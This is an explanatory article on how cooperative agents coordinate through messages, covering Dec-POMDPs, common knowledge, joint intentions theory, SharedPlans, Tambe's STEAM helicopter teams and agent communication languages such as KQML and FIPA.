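# Coordinating cooperative agents through communication: frameworks, their assumptions and how they are tested

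## What coordination by communication is and what it assumes

Coordination by communication means that agents working toward the same goal, called a team, send one another messages to fit their actions together. In this field, an agent is anything that observes, decides and acts, such as a warehouse robot, a program that queries a database, a policy learned by trial and error, or a large language model that works step by step with memory and tools. Engineers build teams because one agent often cannot see enough, remember enough or be in enough places. But even when each agent acts sensibly on what it knows, agents can block one another, do the same job twice or wait for help that never comes. Researchers call this miscoordination.

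### Managing dependencies

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defined coordination as "managing dependencies between activities", and recent work such as *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still starts from that definition. Agents need to coordinate only when what one does affects what another should do, and the kind of dependency suggests how to manage it. For example, three workers who need the same machine can queue for it, take fixed time slots, bid for it or let a manager decide. An engineer who needs a designer's finished drawing has to learn that the drawing is ready.

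Acting at the same time is only one entry on Malone and Crowston's list. Some activities must happen at the same time, but others must not. If two programs update one bank balance at once, for example, the later update can overwrite the deposit recorded by the earlier one. The designer and the engineer coordinate well without ever working at the same time. Two rescuers who search the same room together are synchronised, but they coordinate badly because they duplicate each other's work.

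The definition also covers rivals in a market, because their prices manage dependencies. Cooperative agents are a narrower case, in which all agents are meant to want the same outcome. Even cooperative agents use resources to coordinate, and more coordination is not always worthwhile.

### The shared-reward model

The standard mathematical picture of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) set out in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process describes a world that moves from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action taken in it. The decentralised version splits both the seeing and the acting among several agents. For two agents, in the notation of Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in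 *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, it consists of:

- a set S of states of the world, which the agents may be unable to see in full;
- a set of actions for each agent, A₁ and A₂, from which the pair (a₁, a₂) forms the joint action;
- the probability P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) that the joint action moves the world from state s to state s′;
- a set of private observations for each agent, Ω₁ and Ω₂, with the probability O(o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′) that agent 1 observes o₁ while agent 2 observes o₂;
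- one reward, R(s, a₁, a₂, s′), which scores the step for the team as a whole;
- a horizon T, the number of steps.

Each agent follows a local policy, a rule δᵢ that turns the sequence of its own observations so far into its next action. Solving the problem means finding the pair (δ₁, δ₂) with the highest expected total reward over the T steps. Goldman and Zilberstein let the agents plan together without limit beforehand, but once the process starts, each agent acts only on its own observations. The basic model has no messages, and *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) describes the agents' inability to explicitly share information as a defining feature. To let the agents communicate, a designer has to add a channel, meaning a set of possible messages, usually with a penalty for sending one.

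A small example shows how communication can help a team. A building has two rooms in its east half and two in its west half, and an injured person is in one of the four with equal probability. One searcher can see the whole east half and the other the whole west half. Each must then enter one room. Lifting the casualty takes two people, so the team scores 1 if both enter the correct room and 0 otherwise. One searcher sees which room the casualty is in, while the other sees two empty rooms and knows only that the casualty is in one of the other two. Without communication, no pair of policies succeeds more than half the time. If the searcher who sees the casualty can send one bit ("left room" or "right room"), the team can always succeed, which raises its expected score from 0.5 to 1.

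With four rooms, anyone can find the best plan by hand, but the general problem is very hard because each agent's policy has to fit the other's over every history that either might experience. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. Communication can raise the best score a team can reach, but it did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problem that Goldman and Zilberstein studied.

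### Three jobs for a message

The message "left room" passes information about something in the world that the sender has seen and the receiver has not. In Malone and Crowston's terms, the sender produces a fact, the message delivers it, and the receiver consumes it.

Suppose both searchers have reached the casualty, and the building has a north door and a south door, equally near. Even if both know everything about the building, they may still pull the casualty towards different doors. If each picks a door by tossing a coin, they agree half the time. Saying "I am making for the north door" helps because it tells the other searcher an intention, rather than a fact about the building, and the other can then choose an action to match. A standing rule, "always north", would work as well if both had adopted it. Such a rule is a convention, one of several equally good ways to act that works only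 if everyone follows the same one.

On a larger floor with twenty rooms still unchecked, both searchers might check the same ten. One can prevent this by saying, "You take the even numbers, I take the odd." Malone and Crowston treat task assignment as a special case of sharing a limited resource, here the searchers' time, so it can be handled in the same ways as the queue for the machine.

One sentence can do more than one of these jobs. "East half clear, moving to the stairs" reports what the speaker found, announces what the speaker will do next, and implies that the listener should take the west half. Distinguishing the jobs is still useful because they fail in different ways. A false report misleads the listener about the world, an abandoned intention leaves a partner waiting at the wrong door, and a misunderstood division of labour leaves rooms unsearched because each searcher believes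 the other has checked them.

### Messages, actions and traces

Agents can get information from one another without sending messages. Gildert, Millard and colleagues (2018), in *The Need for Combining Implicit and Explicit Communication in Cooperative Robotic Systems*, call communication explicit when the sender intends another agent to receive the information and sends it over an established channel, such as Wi-Fi or speech. In implicit communication, the receiver infers information from what another agent does. The paper describes an experiment in which a follower robot measured the force and torque that a leader applied to a box the two were moving. The pair did about as well as with reliable explicit messages, although the experimenters doubted that forces alone could convey complex information.

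Whether an action counts as communication depends on what the agents have agreed. Goldman and Zilberstein imagine two robots that plan to meet at one place if the first sees the second at location A, and at another place otherwise. Standing at A is then a signal, because the robots have agreed what it means. Robots could also coordinate on something neither of them controls, such as the weather, by choosing one meeting place for sun and another for rain.

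The value of explicit messages depends on how much the agents can already infer. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained pairs of simulated robots in which only one could see a target that the other had to act on, and allowed them messages of two bits per decision. When two humanoids carried an object by fixed handles, they succeeded 99.9% of the time without messages. Messages added nothing measurable, since each robot could feel through the handles where the other was going. When an aerial observer had to guide a ground vehicle that it could not touch, silent pairs never succeeded, while pairs using a hand-designed code almost always did. The two tasks also differ in robot bodies and goals, so this comparison alone cannot show that physical contact caused the difference. A third task tested this more directly. Two arms held one bar, and the researchers removed the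 bar and the partner's hand from what one arm could sense. Under that condition, the hand-designed code raised success from 49% to 94%.

Agents can also coordinate through marks they leave in a shared environment. This is called stigmergy, and biologists first described it in termites building nests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its forms among language-model agents: shared documents, code repositories, notes on common files and task queues. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested it with four agents whose instructions did not mention other agents. Each agent received a short arithmetic task and a small data store, which the instructions presented as its own workspace. Two of the agents had to find the product of the digit sums of two numbers, but each had only one of the numbers. When the store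 was shared, both submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second version that another researcher built independently. When each agent had a private store that looked exactly the same, they succeeded in none of the 50 runs in either version.

Abrahamsson and colleagues also distinguish reading a trace from coordinating in Malone and Crowston's sense. In one run, an agent opened an entry that another had saved under the same name, judged the value wrong for its own task and submitted its own result. Information had passed from one agent to the other, but they had no dependency to manage. Partners who each held half a problem did have a dependency, and the test for them was whether they fetched the missing half and finished with the right product.

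### What a group knows

A message changes what its receiver knows. It may also change what the sender knows about the receiver, and some joint actions depend on this second effect. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, arranged the possibilities in a hierarchy. For a fact φ and a group of agents, the levels that matter most are these:

- Distributed knowledge, written Dφ: someone who knew everything that each member knows would know φ.
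- "Everyone knows", written Eφ: each member knows φ. Applying it again gives E²φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on up to Eᵏφ for any number k.
- Common knowledge, written Cφ: Eᵏφ holds for every k, without end.

If the two searchers are unsure whether anyone is inside, and each finds one half of the building empty, they have distributed knowledge that the whole building is empty, though neither of them knows it. If each then radios the other and both calls are heard, both know it. For E², where everyone knows that everyone knows, each must also know that the other heard their call.

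The muddy children puzzle shows that the higher levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your head," and then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own head is muddy. Both children reason well, and they answer truthfully and at the same time.

Alice and Bob both know the father's statement, m, before he speaks, because each can see the other's mud. So Em holds, but E²m does not. Alice does not know whether she is muddy herself, and if she were clean, Bob would see a clean forehead and have no way to know m. So Alice does not know that Bob knows m.

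Once the father has told both children together that at least one of them is muddy, this is common knowledge. At the first question each child sees mud on the other and answers "no". Alice can then reason that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, concluded from the father's words that he was muddy, and answered "yes". Since he answered "no", she must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way, and both answer "yes" to the second question. Without the announcement, Alice could learn nothing from Bob's "no", because he would say it whether or not her forehead was clean, and both would answer "no" for ever. Whispering the same words to each child separately would not have helped, because each already knew that at least one of them was muddy and would have learned nothing about what the other knew.

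With k muddy children, the same argument requires Eᵏm and takes k rounds of questions. The public announcement makes m common knowledge, meaning that Eᵏm holds for every k, because everyone heard it and saw everyone else hear it. Some tasks require common knowledge, and Halpern and Moses proved that messages cannot produce it when delivery is not guaranteed.

In this scheme, agents can know only what is true. Theories of teamwork often use belief instead, and their counterpart of common knowledge is mutual belief, in which everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Unlike common knowledge, a team's mutual belief can be false.

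### Six assumptions

The father's announcement works because several conditions hold. The children hear it before they have to answer, it is true, both take it to mean the same thing, speaking carries no penalty, and neither child gains by misleading the other. Frameworks for artificial teams rely on similar conditions, though not all on the same ones. Most of these frameworks come from five research traditions: logics of teamwork, which set out what members must believe and intend; decision theory, which includes the Dec-POMDP; distributed computing, the study of machines that cooperate over networks; reinforcement learning, in which agents learn their policies from reward; and software frameworks that run several language-model agents together.

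1. Messages arrive. Teamwork logics need this when they let an announcement create mutual belief, and language-model frameworks mostly take it for granted. In the basic loop that *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes, an agent produces a message, its peers receive it, and a controller decides who speaks next. Distributed computing is the tradition that has most thoroughly dropped the assumption.

2. Messages arrive in time. Decision theory and reinforcement learning usually divide time into steps and place the message before the action it should inform. Real agents overlap, and Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, warn that members of a language-model team may act on information that has gone stale.

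3. Messages are true. Decision theory and reinforcement learning get sincerity almost free from the shared reward, since a sender that scores only when the team scores has no motive to lie. That does not protect the team from error. Language-model agents can state falsehoods with no motive whatever, and Mieczkowski and colleagues note that such mistakes can spread through a team.

4. Messages are understood alike. The older work on cooperating programs, including theories of teamwork, assumed a known and fixed language, as Goldman and Zilberstein observe, and distributed computing assumes formally specified protocols. Reinforcement learning often builds the assumption in by training sender and receiver together. When Chauhan and Bera paired agents from separate training runs, a test called cross-play, success fell from 98% to 14%. Language-model agents share a natural language but no fixed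 message format, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that meaning can drift from one exchange to the next with no visible error at any step.

5. Sending is free, or has a known cost. Much early work on teams treated messages as free. Decision theory allows a price but expects the designer to know it, although the price may have to cover bandwidth, the risk of exposing information to competitors and the computing needed to compose the message. Two robots that stop to talk while pushing a box also pay in lost pushing time, as Bernstein and colleagues point out. For language models the bill comes in computation, which grows quickly as agents exchange messages.

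6. The goal is shared. Teamwork logics begin from a common goal, the Dec-POMDP writes it into the single reward R, and most reinforcement learning for cooperative teams inherits that reward. Language-model frameworks usually rely on giving every agent the same assignment. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, contrast this case of pure common interest with mixed motives, where agents' interests overlap only in part and problems of trust, deception and commitment arise. If the goal is not shared, the third assumption is in trouble as well, because the sender may now gain from a lie.

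## Commitments a team must make and announce

One agent in a team may learn that their shared goal has been achieved or is impossible while the others are still working toward it. Theories of teamwork are largely about what that agent then owes the others, and much of this work goes back to an example about two cars.

### The convoy

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) contrasts ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time, and road signs coordinate them, but they are not a team. In the convoy, driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows the way home. Suppose each driver intends to do this for as long as the other does, and each knows this about the other.

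Levesque and colleagues argue that these intentions are not enough to keep the convoy together. If A realises that she does not know where B lives, she must give up her intention to lead him there, and nothing in their agreement stops her from speeding away and leaving him confused. If B recognises a street and knows the rest of the way, he has achieved his goal and can pull over.

The convoy can fail even if neither driver learns anything of the kind. When A makes an unexpected turn, B may wrongly conclude that she is lost and make other plans. When B stops with engine trouble, A may assume that he now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop, even though A would have waited. In a proper convoy, B would signal once he knew the way, and until he did, A would assume that he was still following.

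### Weak goals and joint persistent goals

The formal theory, called joint intentions theory, starts with the goals of a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal p if it believes that p is false, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q, its reason for wanting p, no longer holds.

Levesque and colleagues show that this definition cannot be extended to a team simply by replacing "belief" with "mutual belief". Suppose A alone finds out that p is impossible. She must drop the goal, so the two drivers no longer share it. But the definition requires them to share it until they mutually believe that it is finished, and B has heard nothing. It follows that they never had a joint goal. Letting the team drop the goal whenever mutual belief lapses would not work either, because then any doubt about a partner would dissolve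 the agreement.

The solution was to ask a little less of each member than wanting p. A member x has p as a weak goal if one of the following is true:

- x does not believe that p is true yet, and wants it to become true;
- x believes that p is true, and wants the team to believe this mutually;
- x believes that p can never be true, and wants the team to believe this mutually;
- x believes that q no longer holds, and wants the team to believe this mutually.

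The 1990 definition lacks the case about q, which Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, include in their version of 1996. A team then has a joint persistent goal p, relative to q, if three conditions hold:

1. The members mutually believe that p is currently false.
2. They mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds, they mutually believe that each of them has p as a weak goal.

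In symbols, MB stands for mutual belief, MG(p) for the mutual goal, WMG(p) for the mutual belief in weak goals, and □¬p for "p will never be true":

JPG(p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ [WMG(p) until MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q)]

The duty to tell the others can be derived as follows. Let p be the completion of the convoy, which happens when B knows his way home. When B recognises his street, he believes p, so he can no longer want p to become true. But A has not heard, so there is no mutual belief that p is true, and B must still have p as a weak goal. Since he believes p, the only form this weak goal can take is wanting the team to believe p mutually. He keeps this want until the mutual belief exists, so it is a commitment, and the usual way to discharge it is to signal to A. By the same reasoning, A must tell B if she finds that she cannot lead the way, and either driver must tell the other if the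 reason for the trip disappears. The proof assumes that the driver who makes the discovery does not later change their mind about it.

After B's discovery, the joint persistent goal no longer exists, because one of its two holders has stopped wanting p, but B still has a duty to inform the other agent. Levesque and colleagues see the same pattern in contracts, where a party must both do the work and show the other party that it is done. This would explain why contracts normally name concrete deliverables.

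A member of such a team also may not quit merely because it suspects that the other has quit. Levesque and colleagues give two reasons why it is rational to continue, even though the work may be wasted. The partner is committed to saying so if the work is futile, and the joint project would collapse if everyone stopped at the first doubt. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) write that, in return for the overhead of joint activity, agents can share the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

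Agents have a joint intention when they have a joint persistent goal to have done some action together while mutually believing, throughout, that they were doing it. This definition predicts that partners will send other messages besides reports of success or failure. They will say something like "ready" at the start, signal when a turn passes from one to the other, and murmur "uh-huh" along the way to maintain the mutual belief. A joint intention commits each agent to its own part only within the joint action, so someone who has agreed to help lift a piano need not lift one end after the other person has gone home.

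### Request and confirm

A joint persistent goal requires mutual belief, so agents that lack it have to build it, usually with messages. Smith and Cohen treat each message as an attempt, with a goal the sender hopes for and a minimum result the sender intends to secure. For example, someone who asks a colleague to close the door can make sure that the colleague heard and understood, but not that the door will close.

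Between two agents the protocol runs as follows.

1. A requests that B do a task. A's goal is that B does the task and takes on a commitment to A to do it. The minimum result is that B believes the two of them mutually believe that A wants this. By asking, A takes on a persistent weak goal, a weak goal whose wants last until the agent satisfies them or finds them hopeless. If A then learns that the task is done, impossible or irrelevant, A has to tell B.
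2. B confirms or refuses. A confirmation is an assertion that B has taken on the matching persistent weak goal. A refusal is an assertion that B never will, and it releases A from the obligations that came with asking.
3. If B confirms, Smith and Cohen prove that all three conditions of a joint persistent goal hold, and the two are a team.

The duty to resend comes from the minimum result. A intends B to hear and understand the request, and an intention persists until the agent believes it has succeeded or cannot succeed. So if A comes to believe that the request did not get through, A must try again. B has the same duty for its reply, which is also an attempt. The duty covers only hearing and understanding, so A need not keep asking after B refuses.

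Ending a team also takes messages. When B reports that the task is done and A believes it, both can stop pursuing it, but they are still committed to establishing mutual belief that it is done, so A must tell B that she accepts the report. Even a small joint task between two agents can therefore take four messages: request, confirmation, report and acceptance.

The logic does not work well for an agent that changes its mind. If B confirms and later abandons a task that is still possible, most people would say that B broke a joint commitment. Smith and Cohen concede that their model allows only the conclusion that no joint commitment had existed.

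### SharedPlans

Joint intentions theory describes the status of a goal precisely, but it gives less detail on how members choose a method or divide the work. Grosz and Kraus's SharedPlans theory, developed in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (1996), starts from the method. In their main example, Kate and Dan are making dinner together. Kate will make the appetiser, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert jointly.

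In this theory, a recipe is a set of actions and constraints that together amount to doing the task. Kate and Dan have a shared plan if they mutually believe in a common recipe for the dinner, each intends that they make the dinner, each intends that the other succeeds with the parts assigned to them, and there is a plan for every part. Kate's plan for the appetiser can be hers alone, but the dessert needs its own smaller shared plan.

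The theory depends on a distinction between intending to do something and intending that something be the case. Kate intends to make the appetiser, which commits her to working out how and eventually to acting. She also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. This does not commit her to working out how to make lasagna, but it does limit what else she can intend. If the kitchen has one lasagna pan and her spinach squares would need it, she has to choose another appetiser, such as mushroom puffs. Her intention also gives her a reason to help Dan. If he is about to be late because he has to fetch his child from child care, and Kate could go instead, she will consider it.

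Dan must believe that Kate can make the appetiser by some recipe, and that she has a recipe and believes she can carry it out. He doesn't need to know the recipe himself. The two beliefs are separate, since Dan might be confident in Kate while thinking that she lacks confidence in herself. Kate only has to tell him enough to support both.

Most shared plans are partial for most of the time they exist. A group can have a partial plan before it has a recipe, as long as it has agreed on a way to find one, such as looking in a cookbook. A task may also have no one to do it yet. Every member is then at least considering an intention that somebody do the task, and a member that adopts that intention has a reason to volunteer or to persuade someone else. A plan can also become less complete, for example when a member fails at a task and the group has to look for a different recipe.

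### The same message from two theories

Suppose a team has to finish one action before it starts the next, and one member sees that the first is finished. Tambe pointed out in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) that joint intentions and SharedPlans both lead that member to announce it, but for different reasons. Under joint intentions, the member is committed to making the end of the action mutually believed, and the message follows directly from that commitment. Under SharedPlans, the member intends that the team do the second action, and needs further reasoning about how the two actions connect to work out that the team cannot do the second unless everyone knows that the first is over.

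That reasoning can also produce messages that the commitment alone does not. The commitment requires scouts who have finished looking over a battlefield to tell the waiting company, so that it can advance. They should also report where the enemy is, because the company needs the location to choose its attacking positions.

The theories differ most over failure and quitting. If Dan finds that he cannot make the lasagna, he still intends that he and Kate make dinner. Telling her would help the dinner happen, so he considers it, and he will do so unless it conflicts with something else he intends. But if he wants to leave the dinner altogether, the shared plan gives him no reason to say so. He will explain himself only if he has another intention that requires it, for example that Kate should be willing to cook with him again. Grosz and Kraus call the rule in joint intentions "strong and rigid"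 and count this freedom as an advantage, because a designer can choose whether agents explain themselves. The disadvantage is that Kate may wait for a lasagna that nobody is making, much like B in the first version of the convoy.

### STEAM

Tambe wanted such a theory for practical reasons. He was building teams of simulated helicopter pilots for a commercial military training simulator, in which up to eight attack helicopters flew to a holding point, sent scouts ahead, attacked and returned. At first, each pilot program followed coordination plans written for particular situations, which were adequate for two or three pilots with limited behaviour. As the teams grew and expert human pilots began to specify more complex missions, the teams broke down in ways nobody had planned for. Tambe published nine examples from demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996.

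His replacement, STEAM (short for "a Shell for TEAMwork"), is a set of general teamwork rules written in Soar, an architecture for building agents from if-then rules. A pilot's plans now distinguish individual actions, such as hiding behind a hill, from team operators, which the team carries out together, such as engaging the enemy. Each pilot keeps a private picture of the world and its own copy of a team state, its model of what the team mutually believes. A pilot may change the team state only as part of a team operator. STEAM takes its basic commitments from joint intentions. Like SharedPlans, it has the team agree on each step of a common method as it unfolds, with smaller commitments for subteams and individuals beneath the larger ones.

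Four of the nine failures show how the rules work.

In one case, two companies accidentally used the same radio channels. Interference destroyed one commander's opening message, and that company stalled indefinitely. STEAM starts every team operator with a version of a request-and-confirm protocol. The leader broadcasts a request, the others confirm in turn, and nobody begins until everyone has confirmed. If any reply is missing after a time limit, the leader repeats the request. The protocol also settles disagreements crudely, by having subordinates conform to the leader's choice.

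In another, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the company at the battle position. Under STEAM, a pilot acquires a goal to broadcast its private belief that a team operator is finished, impossible or irrelevant if that belief is not already in the team state. The commander therefore has to tell the company before ending the engagement. If a following task needs more detail, the broadcast includes it. A pilot that spots a tank on the route evades it and also tells the team to abandon the flight plan, adding the tank's coordinates and direction. The designer declares in advance which tasks need which details, which saves the pilots the reasoning that SharedPlans would require.

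A third company sent a single scout forward, the scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. STEAM lets the designer declare whether a team operator needs all of its roles or any one of them, and whether one member's role depends on another's. The operator for waiting while scouts survey the battle position needs both the scouts and those who wait. If the only scout is lost and nobody can replace it, the company infers that the operation has failed and flies home instead of continuing to wait.

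The fourth company also waited indefinitely, because its orders had assigned no one to scout. The same declaration reveals the gap, and this time STEAM can repair it. Each pilot looks for members who have the right abilities and whose current duties are not critical to the team. The leader of a suitable subteam then volunteers the subteam and announces the change to everyone, and the subteam drops its conflicting duties. The repair is a team operator, so the whole company is committed to it.

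Tambe reports that the rules address all nine failures, and that benchmark runs of the attack mission avoided almost all of the earlier breakdowns. STEAM teams also took part in about ten large training exercises, where the human experts rated them favourably. This is good evidence that the rules fix known problems, but weaker evidence about new ones, because Tambe designed STEAM after seeing these failures.

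The reuse figures are evidence of how general the rules are. Tambe moved STEAM from the attack mission to a second helicopter mission, in which escorts protect troop transports, and to simulated football in the RoboCup tournament.

| Domain | Rules per agent | STEAM rules used | Reuse of STEAM rules | Team operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack helicopters | 1,575 | 283 | first use | 17 |
| Transport helicopters | 1,333 | 283 | 100% | 14 |
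| Simulated football | 454 | 110 | 38% | 11 |

The transport mission needed no new rules for coordination or communication. But it runs in the same simulator, with the same kind of vehicle, so football is the harder test. Tambe explains the drop to 38% by the players' weak spatial reasoning. They often could not tell that a teammate had failed, for instance in a pass, so they could not use the rules for monitoring roles and repairing the team. General rules of teamwork still depend on agents being able to see how their teammates are doing.

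Tambe also estimated that, without the general rules, each of the 17 team operators in the attack mission would need its own procedures for requesting, confirming and ending, 51 in all. The total would pass a hundred if agents also had to judge which messages were worth sending, as STEAM's pilots do. The general rules made behaviour easier to change too. When the experts decided that the company should evade enemy vehicles instead of flying over them, the programmers wrote the evasion manoeuvre and added one condition under which the flight plan becomes impossible. The existing rules then ensured that a single pilot's sighting reached everyone.

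### Objections and replies

Every version of these theories depends on mutual belief, in which agents have beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on without limit. Singh (1990), in *Group Intentions*, objected that agents would need great reasoning power to handle such nested beliefs and many messages to create them. He added that agents could not create them at all if message delays were unlimited or channels unreliable. Levesque and colleagues had assumed that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief.

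STEAM approximates mutual belief, so its pilots do not reason through nested beliefs about one another. When a team operator ends, the pilot announcing it broadcasts the fact, updates its own copy of the team state and carries on as if everyone now believed it. A pilot repeats unanswered requests at the start of an activity, but it does not wait for the others to acknowledge the end of one. If the broadcast fails, the sender is wrong about what the team believes, and the commander could again fly home alone. Tambe acknowledges that uncertain channels remain an open problem. The approximation seems to have been good enough for most of his missions, since pilots could often see one another and usually had working radios.

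The theories also require messages to be honest. Smith and Cohen explicitly assume that an agent that wants another to believe something also wants the other to know it, which is possible only if it is true. Even when the speaker is sincere and the channel is reliable, the proofs establish only that the speaker believes what it asserts, not that the assertion is true.

Suspicion, like lying, can prevent a joint commitment. If one party doubts that the other shares the goal, or merely thinks that the other doubts it, there is no mutual belief and so no joint commitment, however sincere both may be. Levesque and colleagues think this is why arms treaties and similar agreements usually rest on verification. Their theory defines what each side is trying to recognise in the other, but they do not offer a way to detect deception.

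Singh's larger complaint was that these theories reduce social life to states of mind. Many groups have intentions that not all their members share. The US Senate intends whatever legislation more than half its members intend, and the UN Security Council gives five members a veto. An army keeps its intentions even if it includes drafted pacifists and enemy spies. Ants in a colony may not know that they belong to a group. Mutual belief treats all members alike, so it cannot represent such differences. Singh also regarded the duty to tell others before dropping an intention as a special convention that makes sense only for some groups. He proposed to define a group's intentions in terms of its structure, meaning the strategies its members follow and how they interact.

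Singh tested the mutual-belief accounts on a group with one member. The group's intention should simply be that member's intention, but he argued that under these accounts it becomes an endless series of beliefs about having the intention. Levesque and colleagues prove that their joint goal does reduce to an ordinary persistent goal when the two agents are the same. But the proof assumes that agents know their own beliefs and goals perfectly, which is close to the assumption that Singh thought too strong for a general theory.

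Later work answered part of the complaint about structure. In SharedPlans, only the people doing a task need to know its details, and STEAM's pilots send a subteam's news only to that subteam. But both still require the whole group to hold some core mutual beliefs. The rest of the disagreement comes from a difference in purpose. Singh wanted a theory that an outside observer could use to describe any group, including a bureaucracy or a beehive. Levesque and colleagues wanted to know what holds a group together when something unexpected happens to one member. Ants do well without announcements because their habits fit their environment, but helicopter pilots who coordinated only by habit waited indefinitely for a scout that had died.

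Philosophers disagree about whether shared action needs a special kind of intention. Grosz and Hunsberger describe the two sides in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*. Michael Bratman holds that ordinary intentions are enough if they interlock properly. Each person intends that the group act, partly because of the others' intentions and through plans that fit together, and they mutually believe all of this. John Searle holds that people also have intentions of the form "we intend", which exist in individual heads but do not reduce to "I intend". Raimo Tuomela likewise separates intending as a group member from intending for oneself, and Margaret Gilbert argues that people who act together make a joint commitment to "intend as a body".

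SharedPlans fits Bratman's view. Grosz and Kraus argue that ordinary individual attitudes, including intending that a partner succeed, provide the three things he requires of shared activity: partners respond to one another, commit to the joint activity, and commit to supporting each other. Joint intentions theory is harder to place because it reduces a team's commitment to its members' mental states, as Bratman would want, but one of those states, the weak goal, is not an ordinary intention. The choice matters to a designer because an agent with a built-in joint commitment has to tell its partners when it wants to quit, while an agent with only ordinary intentions will tell them only if it has another reason to.

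Grosz and Hunsberger think the difference lies in the rule for changing intentions, and that both sides have looked for it in the wrong place. The intentions themselves can be ordinary. A person acting alone can fill in the details of a plan at will, for example by deciding to make dinner at a friend's house. When two people intend to make dinner together, one must not decide on Martha's house while the other decides on Larry's. Grosz and Hunsberger therefore require members to update their intentions about the group's activity only in line with the group's decisions. Under this rule, members must communicate more than discoveries about the goal, because they also have to agree on a method, a place, a time and who does what.

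## Message languages, task auctions and agent protocols

Agents need a shared language to agree on a method, a place, a time and a division of work. Kate and Dan have English, but two programs by different programmers have no shared language until someone defines one. Suppose a warehouse robot sends its dispatcher the line "pallet 7, dock 4, 4". It could be a report that the pallet is at the dock, an order to take it there, or an offer to take it there in four minutes. To use the line, the dispatcher has to know the type of act (report, order or offer), the content language (the grammar that tells items from destinations), the vocabulary (which settles whether the last 4 means minutes or boxes) and the reply the robot expects.

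### From speech acts to FIPA

The separation of an act from its content comes from philosophy. J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people who say "I promise" or "I name this ship" are doing something rather than describing it. John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969) worked out conditions for such acts. A promise, for instance, must concern something the speaker will do later, and a sincere promiser intends to do it. The same content can serve several acts. "The door is closed", "Is the door closed?" and "Close the door" all concern the same door being shut.

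KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, turned this idea into software in the early 1990s, in a research programme funded by the US defence department. Each message has a wrapper that names the act, such as "ask-one", "tell" or "achieve", and carries the content inside in whatever language the two programs share. A program that relays messages can read only the wrapper. But as Smith and Cohen complained in 1996, KQML let designers add new acts freely and did not precisely define the existing ones, so one designer could not be sure that another's "tell" meant the same thing. They also repeated an earlier argument that KQML's long list contained only two types of act, requests and assertions, with many kinds of content.

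The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, kept the wrapper and formally defined each of its 22 acts. In FIPA's language, the robot's line could become the following message, with names shortened.

| Field | Value | What it tells the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Act | propose | This is an offer to do something on stated conditions |
| Sender, receiver | robot-1, dispatcher | Who is offering, and to whom |
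| Content | ((action robot-1 (deliver pallet-7 dock-4)) (= (minutes) 4)) | The action on offer and its condition |
| Language | fipa-sl | Which grammar to use to read the content |
| Ontology | warehouse | Which vocabulary defines "deliver" and "minutes" |
| Protocol | fipa-contract-net | The robot expects an acceptance or a rejection |
| In-reply-to | call-A | Which call for offers this one answers |
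| Reply-by | 10:02 | When the robot stops waiting |

A receiver that cannot process a message can reply with "not-understood", another of the 22 acts. This doesn't detect a vocabulary mismatch, because the ontology field holds only a name. If robot-1 counts minutes from the award and the dispatcher counts them from the call, both will process the message without error but calculate different arrival times for the pallet.

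### Private beliefs or public commitments

FIPA defined its acts by what the sender believes and wants. Agent i may send agent j an "inform" with content φ only if

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Here Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. The rest of the formula means that i does not believe that j already has a view on φ, whether a firm belief one way or the other (Bif) or only a leaning (Uif). The intended effect is Bⱼφ, that j comes to believe φ. Smith and Cohen define request and confirm similarly.

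A log of messages does not show what the agents believed. Michael Wooldridge, in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998), pointed out that checking whether a program obeys a definition based on beliefs requires a way to determine what the program believes, and that nobody has a general method for doing this with arbitrary code. Singh, the critic of group intentions, concluded in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998) that if companies are to connect agents they built separately, an outsider must be able to tell who broke the rules.

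Singh's alternative defines a message by what it publicly commits the sender to. Later work in this line writes a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). The robot's offer creates

C(robot-1, dispatcher, job awarded, pallet 7 at dock 4 within 4 minutes).

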